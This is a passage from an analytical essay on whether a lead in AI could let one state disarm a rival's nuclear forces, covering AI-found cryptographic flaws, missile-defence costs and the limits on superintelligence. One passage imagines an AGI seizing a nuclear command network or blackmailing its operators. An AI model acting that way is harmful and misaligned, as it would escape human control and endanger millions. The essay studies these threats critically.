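Most networks protect their messages with cryptography, which tends to rely on the same few mathematical methods. A flaw in one of those methods could affect systems that otherwise have nothing in common. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using one of the company's models had found better attacks on a new signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

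By December the findings were more serious. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics itself. They don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

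Two developers with models of similar quality separately made discoveries of the same kind within months of each other. Both companies expect others to follow, and they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". If this is typical, a leader a few months ahead that hopes to exploit a secret weakness might have it to itself for only a few months.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The companies are withholding the exact dates and don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. Both are American, and Pimpale notes that researchers often change laboratories and take what they know with them, so the two companies are probably closer to each other than either is to a rival state's secret programme. The public record is also biased, because an intelligence agency that had found such a weakness alone would have had good reason to say nothing.

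The same episode shows that removing a weakness takes much longer than learning of it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their systems to the new standards. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, which could be almost seven months after the announcement. Both are wealthy software companies that know what the problem is. The National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive US government systems to speed up their own move, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wants them to be able to change algorithms quickly. New algorithms can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. The agency's advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A leader might learn a good deal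 from old recordings about how a rival's command network operates.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any nuclear command network relies on them. Being able to read an enemy's messages also falls far short of being able to block them or forge a convincing order.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) favours the defender. It starts from the view that ordinary defences no longer suffice, because AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. The company and its partner Theorem had Anthropic's AI model, Claude, write mathematical proofs about the compiled code of 123 widely used software libraries. A separate program checks every step of each proof. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. The work also uncovered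 bugs that had gone undetected for years.

A correct proof rules out a whole class of flaws, including those that only a much more capable AI could have found. With repairs alone, the laggard knows only that its own AI can't find any more flaws, and the leader's better AI still might. In the example with five networks, a proof would raise the share of flaws repaired in that class to 100 percent, however far ahead the leader was. The laggard's AI would only need to be good enough to write the proof.

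The proofs so far cover much less than a command network. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that particular test programs won't crash or misuse memory on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of one kind of computer. They don't cover faulty hardware, a bribed technician, or mistakes in what the designers asked a program to do. They also wouldn't have helped with the weaknesses that the companies announced in December, because a program can carry out a cryptographic method perfectly and still be insecure if the method is weak.

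### What happens when the orders stop

Even if the leader silenced the whole network, every missile would still be there with a crew able to fire it, so the leader would only have gained time to destroy the weapons. Half an hour of silence might be enough to destroy most of the silos, because the leader's land-based missiles could reach them in that time. Against submarines, a delay of hours or even days would hardly help unless the leader was already following every one. In Stefanick's example, two hunting submarines needed 63 days to search a single patrol zone once.

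Governments have also prepared for losing contact with their nuclear forces. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. As Lalwani explains in the 80,000 Hours interview, a commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. Hacking a network can't withdraw an order that is already on board, and a long loss of contact might help persuade the commander to open the letter.

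Perimeter, or Dead Hand, is a Soviet-built Russian system that is reportedly still active. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the national command. Pimpale thinks it only passes launch authority to officers in a bunker, who then decide whether to fire. He cites a retired Soviet general who said that planners considered a fully automatic system but rejected it as too likely to start a war by accident. On either account, killing the government in Moscow would not prevent retaliation.

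An attack on the rival's leadership might delay retaliation while authority is handed over. Pimpale guesses that the handover would take 5 to 15 minutes, although elsewhere in the essay he suggests more than 30. The shorter delay might end before land-based missiles arrived, but the longer one would not. No government has published the real figure, and the country with the AI lead would have little chance of measuring it. American presidents have authorized some military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, but the details are secret, and China has disclosed no procedure.

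A laggard that feared for its network could write sealed orders of its own or give more commanders the authority to fire. Both steps would make a cyberattack less useful to the leader without requiring AI, but they would also increase the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. Pimpale's concern about attacks on a government would give the leader another reason to hesitate. A government that had lost most of its weapons but few of its cities might decide to negotiate. If the leader had killed the government's members or cut them off, nobody could order the remaining crews not to fire.

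## Could a lead make missile defence affordable?

Once a surviving crew has fired, the leader can only try to shoot the missiles down. Pimpale thinks a defence against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal is implausible, but that good enough AI and three to five years of construction could produce one against the few dozen missiles a first strike might miss.

### How good the defence must be

A few dozen missiles can carry many warheads. Suppose one submarine escapes with 200 warheads, the highest figure Winter-Levy gives, and the defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average two would get through, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, the defence would need about a 99.97 percent chance of stopping each one. If only 20 warheads survived, a defence with a 99 percent chance of stopping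 each would have about an 82 percent chance of stopping them all.

The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, in Alaska and California. According to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), they were designed to defend against countries like North Korea and Iran, not Russia or China. Pimpale reports that each has a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at the same warhead raises that to about 96 percent, but then there are only enough for 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is about 63 percent. Russia defends only Moscow, and China has no publicly known nationwide system.

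Firing more interceptors at each warhead could in principle make up for a poor hit rate. If misses were independent, firing eleven of the same interceptors at each of 200 warheads would give about a 97 percent chance of stopping them all. The 2,200 interceptors needed would cost $154 billion at the price of $70 million each that Pimpale cites, or $6.6 billion at the $3 million each he expects AI to make possible.

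But misses are often not independent, because several interceptors can chase the same wrong object. Ground-based interceptors usually meet a warhead while it is coasting through space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. If the submarine's missiles released ten convincing decoys for every warhead, the leader would need 24,200 interceptors, which would cost about $73 billion even at the lower price. Air resistance separates decoys from warheads once they re-enter the atmosphere, but by then less than a minute remains, and each battery can protect only a small area.

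Pimpale suggests using lasers to identify the decoys. A short pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, and the puff of vapour would push a light decoy off course but barely affect a warhead. The laggard could make its decoys heavier, but each missile would then carry fewer warheads. He also expects each interceptor to carry dozens of small kill vehicles, the parts that collide with warheads. The United States once explored kill vehicles weighing about 10 pounds. Warheads can't shrink nearly as much, because each has to contain a nuclear bomb. With such improvements, he thinks it highly likely that a defence could handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. But even if the defence had a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each of those 320 warheads, at least one would get through about a quarter of the time.

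### The cost-exchange ratio when both sides have AI

Pimpale illustrates how AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio with an example in which the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. But the same article forecasts only a tenfold cut, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile it has to stop.

In his longer essay, Pimpale considers cutting the price of an interceptor from $70 million to $3 million. That 23-fold cut would give the defence a cost advantage of about two to one if the ratio started at ten to one against it. But some of the saving doesn't depend on AI. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could already make the interceptor for perhaps a quarter of today's price, or about $17.5 million. Any country with an efficient rocket industry could make that part of the saving, and AI would have to provide only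 the remaining sixfold cut.

All these figures assume that the laggard's missiles stay at the same price. If the leader cuts the cost of interceptors by a factor a, and the laggard cuts the cost of missiles by a factor b, a ratio of 10 becomes

10b / a

| Leader's cut | Ratio if the laggard makes no cut | Ratio after a twofold cut | Ratio after a fivefold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 | 2 | 5 |
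| 23-fold | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 50-fold | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A laggard that manages a fivefold cut forces the leader to make a fiftyfold one just to reach parity.

The formula also shows roughly how far ahead the leader would need to be. Suppose AI halves the cost of weapons every year in both countries, and the laggard is a year behind. Then a is always twice b, and the ratio stays at 5. To reach parity, the leader would need a lead of about 3.3 years, because 2^3.3 is about 10. If costs halved every six months, the leader would need a lead of about 20 months. These rates are invented, but a lead of a few months would change the ratio little unless costs were falling extremely fast.

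The leader might be able to afford missile defence even without cost parity, because it may be richer and has to intercept only the missiles its strike misses. If one missile in twenty survives, each missile the laggard builds adds only a twentieth of a missile to the expected retaliation. Leaving aside the cost of the strike, this would reduce a cost ratio of 10 to 0.5 before any savings from AI. That 20-fold reduction is almost as large as Pimpale's whole 23-fold saving.

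The laggard would respond by spending on the weapons most likely to survive. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025) projects that China's submarine fleet will be able to carry at least 132 missiles by 2035, up from 72. The leader also can't plan for the average number of surviving missiles, because all the missiles on a submarine are lost or survive together.

### Which costs can AI cut?

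Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, to show how much of the cost of aerospace hardware is office work. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. Producing and launching the rockets takes the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made everything else free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production and launch costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

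Production costs include a lot of engineering, and so do the prices of purchased parts. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. It can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand, because the cost of research and testing is spread over few sales. AI could make parts like this much cheaper. It would reduce the cost of the silos that hold American interceptors by less, because most of the roughly $21 million cost of each silo is manual labour and materials. If every interceptor needed its own silo, cutting the cost of an interceptor from $70 million to $3 million would reduce the cost of the pair only from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors in batteries to avoid this.

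The cost of interceptors may be able to fall further than the cost of missiles. The laggard has already paid to design its missiles, so better design tools would save it less, and AI can't make plutonium out of cheaper materials. By contrast, an interceptor's accuracy depends heavily on software, which AI improves quickly.

However, the laggard can tolerate much more failure than the leader. It loses little if one missile in ten breaks down, while the leader could lose a city if its defence fails once. Commercial space companies have made launches far cheaper, but the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) warns that such savings often come with lower reliability, which might be unacceptable for missile defence.

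The laggard can use decoys to make the defence more expensive, even if its missiles get no cheaper. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that decoys lower the cost of overwhelming a defence. A decoy used in space needs no warhead or precise guidance, so it is probably cheaper to make than an interceptor that has to recognise it as a decoy. A weaker AI might be good enough to design such decoys.

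### Why interceptors in orbit come in thousands

The best time to destroy a missile is during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, because it is bright, fragile and hasn't yet released its warheads and decoys. An interceptor has to be close to reach it in time, and safe bases on land or at sea are usually too far away. Interceptors would therefore usually have to be in orbit, but satellites keep moving, so most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment.

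*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says that the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 reliably. The number comes from the American Physical Society study, which Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, co-chaired. Because the Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for only about 170 seconds, the physicists calculated that at least 1,600 interceptors had to be in orbit for one to be within range, if the system fired almost automatically. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raised the number to 3,600. A Hwasong-15, which uses liquid fuel and burns for 289 seconds, would require only about 400.

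Calling a defence with 1,600 interceptors reliable would overstate what it could do, because the calculation assumes that every interceptor works and leaves Alaska and some northern cities undefended. The 1,600 interceptors could counter many missiles launched one after another, since their motion brings new ones into position about every 200 seconds. But when missiles are launched together from the same area, the number of interceptors needed grows with the number of missiles. Ten Hwasong-18s launched at once would require 16,000 to 36,000 interceptors.

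This matters for a surviving submarine, the case that worries Pimpale most. He reasons that a salvo of ten missiles takes ten times as many interceptors as one. But he assumes that a submarine fires about one missile a minute, so it could launch only about four in any 200 seconds. If they resembled the Hwasong-18, about 6,400 interceptors would be enough with automatic firing, or 14,400 with 30 seconds allowed for a decision. A submarine that fired faster, or two that fired together from the same area, would require more.

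Other analysts get lower figures. According to The Cipher Brief, the defence analyst Todd Harrison estimates that stopping a salvo of ten missiles would require about 9,500 interceptors in orbit. The trade publisher IDGA reports that the Congressional Budget Office modelled 7,800 satellites that could fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles. The figures differ largely because analysts make different assumptions about how long the missiles burn and how quickly the defence reacts. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, infer that the budget office allowed only about 15 seconds between a missile's launch and the interceptor's.

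### What the laggard's engines do to the price

Lair and colleagues calculate the size of a constellation from a model that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. Let N be the number of missiles launched together, A the area of the Earth that the interceptors pass over, and d the distance from which an interceptor can reach the missiles in time. The number needed in orbit is roughly

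NA / (πd²)

The distance d is mainly the interceptor's speed multiplied by the time left after the defence has detected the launch and decided to fire. Because the formula squares d, small changes in that time have a large effect.

For China's Hami field, which has 110 silos, Lair and colleagues assume missiles that burn for 190 seconds, a 30-second reaction time and interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres per second. They find that the United States would need 27,319 interceptors, more than twice the number of Starlink satellites now in orbit. Building and launching them would cost about $118 billion. Each year, a fifth of them would need replacing as their orbits decayed, at a cost of another $23.5 billion. The estimate assumes that each interceptor costs only $1.3 million, excluding launch, which they consider unrealistically low. By comparison, the US military's ship-launched SM-3 IIA interceptor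 will cost $29.9 million in 2027.

A successful first strike would greatly reduce the number of interceptors needed. If only five of the 110 missiles got away, the formula would give about 1,240 interceptors, costing a little over $5 billion. But if the strike failed because the laggard launched on warning and all 110 missiles left their silos, a leader that had sized its defence for five would be about 26,000 interceptors short.

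Better AI could shorten the reaction time. Cutting it from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed for Hami by about 16 percent, from 27,319 to 22,985. But people would then have practically no time to decide whether to fire, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. Lair and colleagues add that a more automatic system would be easier to fool with cheap, unarmed missiles.

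The laggard could gain much more by making its missiles burn faster. Lair and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only about 5 percent heavier than a normal one. By their formula, the number of interceptors needed for Hami would then rise nearly fivefold, to about 130,000. The laggard would have to replace or rebuild its missiles, but solid-fuel rocket engines are a mature technology that doesn't depend on frontier AI.

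Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors could cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch, whereas Lair and colleagues estimate $4.3 million each. Launch accounts for about 70 percent of the latter figure. Lair and colleagues use SpaceX's current commercial price of about $4,200 per kilogram, while Pimpale expects a price of about $100 per kilogram on a fully reusable rocket. Much of his saving would therefore come from better rockets. He also leaves out the cost of replacing interceptors every few years.

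The table applies both prices to Hami. It shows how many dollars the leader would have to spend on defences in orbit for each dollar the laggard spent on adding missiles, using the American Physical Society's rough price of $20 million per intercontinental missile. The last column assumes that a first strike destroys 95 percent of the missiles, and it excludes the cost of the strike.

| Price of an interceptor in orbit | Missile's burn time | Ratio if every missile is launched | Ratio if one in twenty survives |
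|---|---|---|---|
| $4.3 million | 190 seconds | 53 | 2.7 |
| $4.3 million | 100 seconds | 250 | 13 |
| $200,000 | 190 seconds | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| $200,000 | 100 seconds | 12 | 0.6 |

At Pimpale's price, the defence is still a bad bargain against an intact silo field, but a good one after a strike that destroys nearly everything. If the laggard also used AI to make its missiles five times cheaper, every ratio in the table would be five times as high. After such a strike, the leader would still spend less than the laggard against slow-burning missiles (a ratio of 0.6), but more against fast-burning ones (a ratio of 3). Whether the defence is affordable therefore depends at least as much on how much the strike destroys and how fast the laggard's missiles burn as on how cheaply AI can build interceptors.

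The American Physical Society's own ratio is much worse for the defence. The society found that adding one $20 million missile to a salvo could force the defence to spend about 1,000 times as much, but it used older, higher prices for launches and hardware. It accepts that cheaper launches could cut the cost of the defence by a factor of ten or more. It also expects American missile defences to remain weak for at least 15 years. Like Stefanick's forecast for submarines, that one could soon be out of date if AI sped up research. Even then, most satellites would still be in the wrong place when a missile was launched.

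### Golden Dome so far

The United States is already trying to build a defence of this kind. President Trump ordered the programme, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025 and required it to include interceptors in space. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reports a government cost estimate of $185 billion. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years for an expansive version, and another of more than $6 trillion for a robust layer of space-based interceptors alone. These estimates are for systems of very different sizes.

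Space-based interceptors are the main reason the official estimates disagree. They make up about 70 percent of the Congressional Budget Office's total, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told Congress in April 2026 that the interceptors might be too expensive even for Golden Dome, as Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome’s 12-figure spending* (2026) reports. By May they were no longer essential to the plan, and the Pentagon would include them only if industry offered an affordable price. Cheaper engineering could therefore decide whether the United States builds them.

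The schedule is just as uncertain. The Trump administration has estimated three years for Golden Dome, while the American Physical Society thinks designing and building a constellation to defend against North Korea alone would take a decade or more. Even three years of highly visible construction would give a laggard time to respond.

The laggard could respond by attacking the constellation. Grego and David Mosher, a nuclear policy analyst at RAND, pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It Would Take Thousands* that the interceptors have to fly in low orbits, where even short-range missiles can reach them. A 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, cited by Lair and colleagues, estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit. Lair and colleagues caution that the anti-satellite missiles Russia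 and China have tested probably cost much more than the study assumed. Pimpale argues, however, that a laggard that had just suffered a disarming strike would have few sites left from which to attack satellites. But the laggard could attack earlier, while the constellation was still incomplete.

### Weapons that avoid missile defence

States can deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles fly low, and hypersonic gliders separate from their rockets and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, so ground radars detect both late. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo intended to cross an ocean on its own and attack coastal targets. Fearon writes that Russian worries about American missile defence, and about the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited it, seem to have encouraged such projects. He expects near-perfect missile defence to push states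 towards undersea and covert delivery.

Pimpale doesn't think these weapons would save the laggard. Gliders are heavy, so he guesses that a submarine would carry only three to five. Interceptors in orbit could also attack them during the boost phase, like any other missile. Cruise missiles mostly depend on aircraft or submarines that a first strike would probably have destroyed. He notes that outsiders haven't verified Russia's claims about Poseidon and that it can threaten only coasts. He argues that sonar near major ports could detect it in time for ordinary torpedoes to stop it. He also expects that a leader able to find missile submarines could find Poseidon and the submarines that carry it.

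These are good reasons to doubt that Poseidon is a wonder weapon, but they are less reassuring to a leader that has to be nearly certain of stopping everything. If the leader had a 95 percent chance of stopping every missile and a 90 percent chance of stopping everything else, and the two were independent, it would escape all damage only about 86 percent of the time. Each new means of delivery could also require its own sensors and weapons, so the leader might have to pay for several defences. Russia has been developing Poseidon without a significant AI industry, which is evidence that a country can pursue such weapons without being close to the frontier of AI.

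## Which matters more, the gap or the level of AI?

If both sides' AI improves at the same pace, a leader's chance of disarming its rival may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the task. In some tasks, the leader only has to be better than its rival. In others, its advantage disappears once the rival is good enough, and in still others, more AI helps neither side.

### Ratio, threshold and ceiling contests

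In a ratio contest, only relative ability matters. The hunt inside a bastion is close to this, because the laggard's chance of finding an intruder first depends only on the ratio of the two sides' detection rates. If better AI doubles both rates, that chance stays the same. If it doubles only the intruder's rate, a three in four chance falls to three in five. The cost of missile defence is similar, because cutting the cost of interceptors and missiles by the same proportion leaves their relative cost unchanged.

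In a threshold contest, the laggard only has to reach a certain level, however far ahead the leader is. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar no matter how good the software that analyses the echoes is, and a leader can't hack a sealed order in a submarine's safe. Some thresholds require AI that can, for example, prove a program has no flaws of a certain kind, but it doesn't have to match the leader's AI. A threshold can also rise, so that mesh is no longer enough once the leader has lasers that detect exhaust gas.

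In a ceiling contest, physics or missing information stops both sides. *The Singularity May Be Near*, a 2017 paper, gives the example of checkers, where more intelligence can't improve a program's play once it has worked out the best move in every position. Similarly, if a nuclear launcher leaves a tunnel among 20 identical-looking decoys, a superintelligence can do no better than a child at picking it out from the same pictures. Ceilings sometimes help the leader instead, since no AI can design a silo that would survive a nuclear explosion right on top of it.

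### How the balance changes when both sides grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more. Earlier writers often described the balance between offence and defence as a single ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence. If one ratio held at every level of spending, the outcome of a conflict would depend only on how much the attacker spent relative to the defender. For example, if $3 million were just enough to overcome $1 million, $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million.

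Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the single ratio with a function, F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect if it invests A and the defender invests D. They then keep the ratio of A to D fixed, let both grow, and see whether the attacker does better or worse. They also fix the level of success and find what ratio the attacker needs to reach it.

Their simplest example is a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. Each point has room for at most one unit of troops. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker packs its troops into as few points as possible.

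If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole army to a point defended by a tenth of a unit. It loses twice that amount, and the remaining 0.8 units break through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units break through, and with four, 0.8 do. With five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than one unit at any of them. Numbers matter until equal growth brings the defender to this threshold, after which even an attacker with ten times as many troops would fail.

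France's Maginot Line illustrates the early part of this pattern. The French didn't extend it along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

### Flaws in software

Their other main example is the search for software flaws, which bears directly on nuclear command networks. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws. The leader finds A of them and the laggard finds and repairs D, at random and independently. The leader can use only the flaws that the laggard has missed, which on average number

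A × (1 − D/100)

The table shows the result when the leader is no better than the laggard and when it finds twice as many flaws, capped at all 100.

| Flaws the laggard finds | Left for an equal leader | Left for a leader twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |

In both columns the leader does best when the laggard finds about half the flaws. When the laggard finds nearly all of them, being twice as good gives the leader almost no advantage. This makes it hard to put a fixed value on a lead in cyberwarfare. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes the scenario *AI 2027*, in which American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". On this model, that lead would help much more at a middling level of AI than at a very high one.

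The model counts flaws, but a leader may need only one. If the laggard's chances of catching each of the 100 flaws are independent, it must catch each with 99.95 percent probability to be 95 percent sure that none is left. The leader has to meet the same standard against each of a hundred mobile launchers. Keeping several different networks would again make the laggard's task much easier.

The model also leaves out any new flaws that are added. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear. They consider the shorter-run effect ambiguous. Equal growth helps attackers at first, but automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker. A laggard whose AI resembles the leader's would benefit from this overlap.

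### Where equal growth helps the other side

Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute the shift from offence to defence to four conditions. First, a fully defended point must hold. Second, the defender must be able to defend every point fully if it invests enough. Third, at lower levels of investment, gaps must remain that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail as a whole if it fails at all of them.

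They doubt that missile defence meets the condition about defending every point. Their example is a warship that fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a probability P of hitting, the average number of missiles that get past is

A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If A and D grow at the same rate, D/A stays the same and the number of missiles that get past the defense grows in proportion to A. The defender can't prevent this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

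In a nuclear war the leader would be the defender at this stage, so equal growth in missiles and interceptors would help the laggard. If the leader fired four interceptors at each warhead, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting, an average of 0.8 out of 20 warheads would get through, and 8 out of 200. So if AI cut the cost of missiles and interceptors by the same proportion and both sides bought ten times as many, the leader would suffer ten times as many hits.

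Better interceptors could reverse that result. If their chance of hitting rose from 55 to 80 percent and misses were independent, only about 0.3 of the 200 warheads would get through on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish this kind of improvement from growth in numbers. Technology can add more of the same weapons, change how well they work, or create a new form of conflict. Their scaling results cover only the first of these effects.

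The same reasoning can also work against a laggard that is trying to hide. Its launchers can move between satellite passes if the leader has only a few satellites, but enough satellites would leave no gaps, just as the defender in the invasion example left no gaps along the border. The laggard can respond by covering its roads, which are also finite. Whichever side finishes first could hold the advantage even if its AI is only slightly better than its rival's, or no better at all.

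So a leader with a constant twofold advantage can't assume that waiting will help it. Its prospects against a command network might peak and then decline, while its prospects against decoys stay about the same. The conclusion would change if the lead were instead constant in months and AI progress accelerated, because the ratio between the two sides would grow.

### Fearon's complaint about imaginary powers

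These models deal with abilities that people can already describe, but much of the disagreement about superintelligence concerns abilities that nobody can describe. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares the debate to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go.

Fearon illustrates the problem with an imaginary exchange. Someone suggests that AGI could take control of a nuclear command network, and the answer is to disconnect the network completely from outside systems. The next suggestion is that the AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network. Fearon has no answer to that, but he doubts that nuclear deterrence would even be among the five worst problems in such a world. If the AI instead builds a perfect missile defence, the lagging state could smuggle weapons into the leader's country. If the AI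 can also detect all smuggling, Fearon says only that this "would really be something."

He objects that an analyst who may assume any power consistent with physics can always invent another threat, and no policy can protect against all of them. The only rational response would then be to destroy all advanced AI projects everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build such an AI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. So the more power supporters of a race attribute to superintelligence, the harder it is for them to explain why anyone should have that power.

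Lindsay makes a related objection, that a writer can prove anything from a contradiction. He finds one in a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others, which predicts both that leaders will no longer be able to trust their most solid intelligence and that machines will kill with little uncertainty. A disarming strike would need that certainty and would have to succeed despite the unreliable intelligence. Both predictions could still come true if the side ahead in AI gained the certainty and its rival had the unreliable intelligence, so the contradiction isn't complete. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. That forecast has become much harder to defend since he wrote, but his objection doesn't depend on it.

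### Limits on any AI

Fearon tries to set limits on what any AI could do, while accepting that they can't be tight. The most obvious limits are the laws of physics. He is confident, for example, that no AI will invent faster-than-light travel.

Private randomness is another, as when a submarine captain chooses a route by tossing a coin. An AI that knew the coin's exact speed and spin could predict how it would land, but the AI has no way to measure them. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that has already won over whoever tosses the coin.

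He also doubts that AI could precisely predict complex events, such as whether a particular war would turn nuclear, because too many hidden interactions affect the outcome. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains why greater intelligence can't remove this limit in chaotic systems, where tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because errors grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings. A leader waiting for clear skies over every submarine would face this limit when forecasting the weather.

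Fearon's last bound is that people have to turn even a brilliant weapon design into a military force. To do so, many organisations with conflicting interests must make thousands of decisions about factories, training and procedures. Better AI might help with each decision, but it can't reconcile the organisations' interests.

RAND researchers have tried to study such limits more systematically. Fearon cites a working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which offers a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on AGI and discusses those set by computational complexity and the laws of physics. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, builds on earlier RAND work of this kind, adds limits from information theory, and suggests that engineers could use these limits to design defences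 that would hold even against a superintelligence.

One of their examples is the one-time pad, a code in which the sender combines a message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. Every possible message of that length fits the coded text equally well, so an eavesdropper without the key learns only the message's length. Unlike the cryptography in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses, the one-time pad doesn't rely on a mathematical problem being hard. Fearon similarly suggests protecting nuclear orders with printed tables of random codes. A forger would have a one in a trillion chance of guessing a random twelve-digit code, whatever AI they used.

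The laggard can make such tables without AI, but it has to print them, deliver them and keep spies away from them. The tables also can't stop the leader from jamming the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that no defence is perfect. They hope to make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect, and they describe their central claim as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Which limits would protect a nuclear arsenal?

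Computational complexity is probably the weakest of these protections because much of the theory is about the worst case, as Lin pointed out in reply to Geist. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, a 2016 paper, argued that even exponential improvement in computers would not be enough to solve some problems, but it acknowledged the same limitation of the theory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does too, noting that approximate methods often need far less computing than the theoretical bounds suggest. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do.

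*Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate rewards. For example, a player with a 55 percent chance of winning each round has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 rounds. Such an advantage would help in an ordinary war, where winning most battles may be enough, but much less in a disarming strike, where the leader has to win almost every encounter. The same player has only about a 0.25 percent chance of winning ten rounds in a row.

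Missing information is a much firmer limit, but it mainly restricts prediction. If a submarine chooses its route by coin toss, a rival can't predict where it will go tomorrow, but the coin toss doesn't prevent the rival from detecting where it is now. Avoiding detection depends on physical facts, such as how quickly the submarine's noise and magnetic field fade with distance. Those facts limit known sensors, but a leader with sufficiently advanced AI might find a different signal to measure.

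### The argument from unknown inventions

The best reply to Fearon is that his countermeasures address threats people have already imagined. According to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND warned a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, predicts that a sufficiently strong AI would be able to upend nuclear deterrence, perhaps by a means nobody has imagined yet.

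Experts have missed such inventions before. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament that the bomber would always get through. Three years later British scientists showed that they could detect an aircraft by the radio waves it reflected, and by 1940 radar stations were guiding fighters towards German bombers. Radar changed the air war, but many bombers still reached British cities. An invention can prove experts wrong and still be far less reliable than a disarming strike requires.

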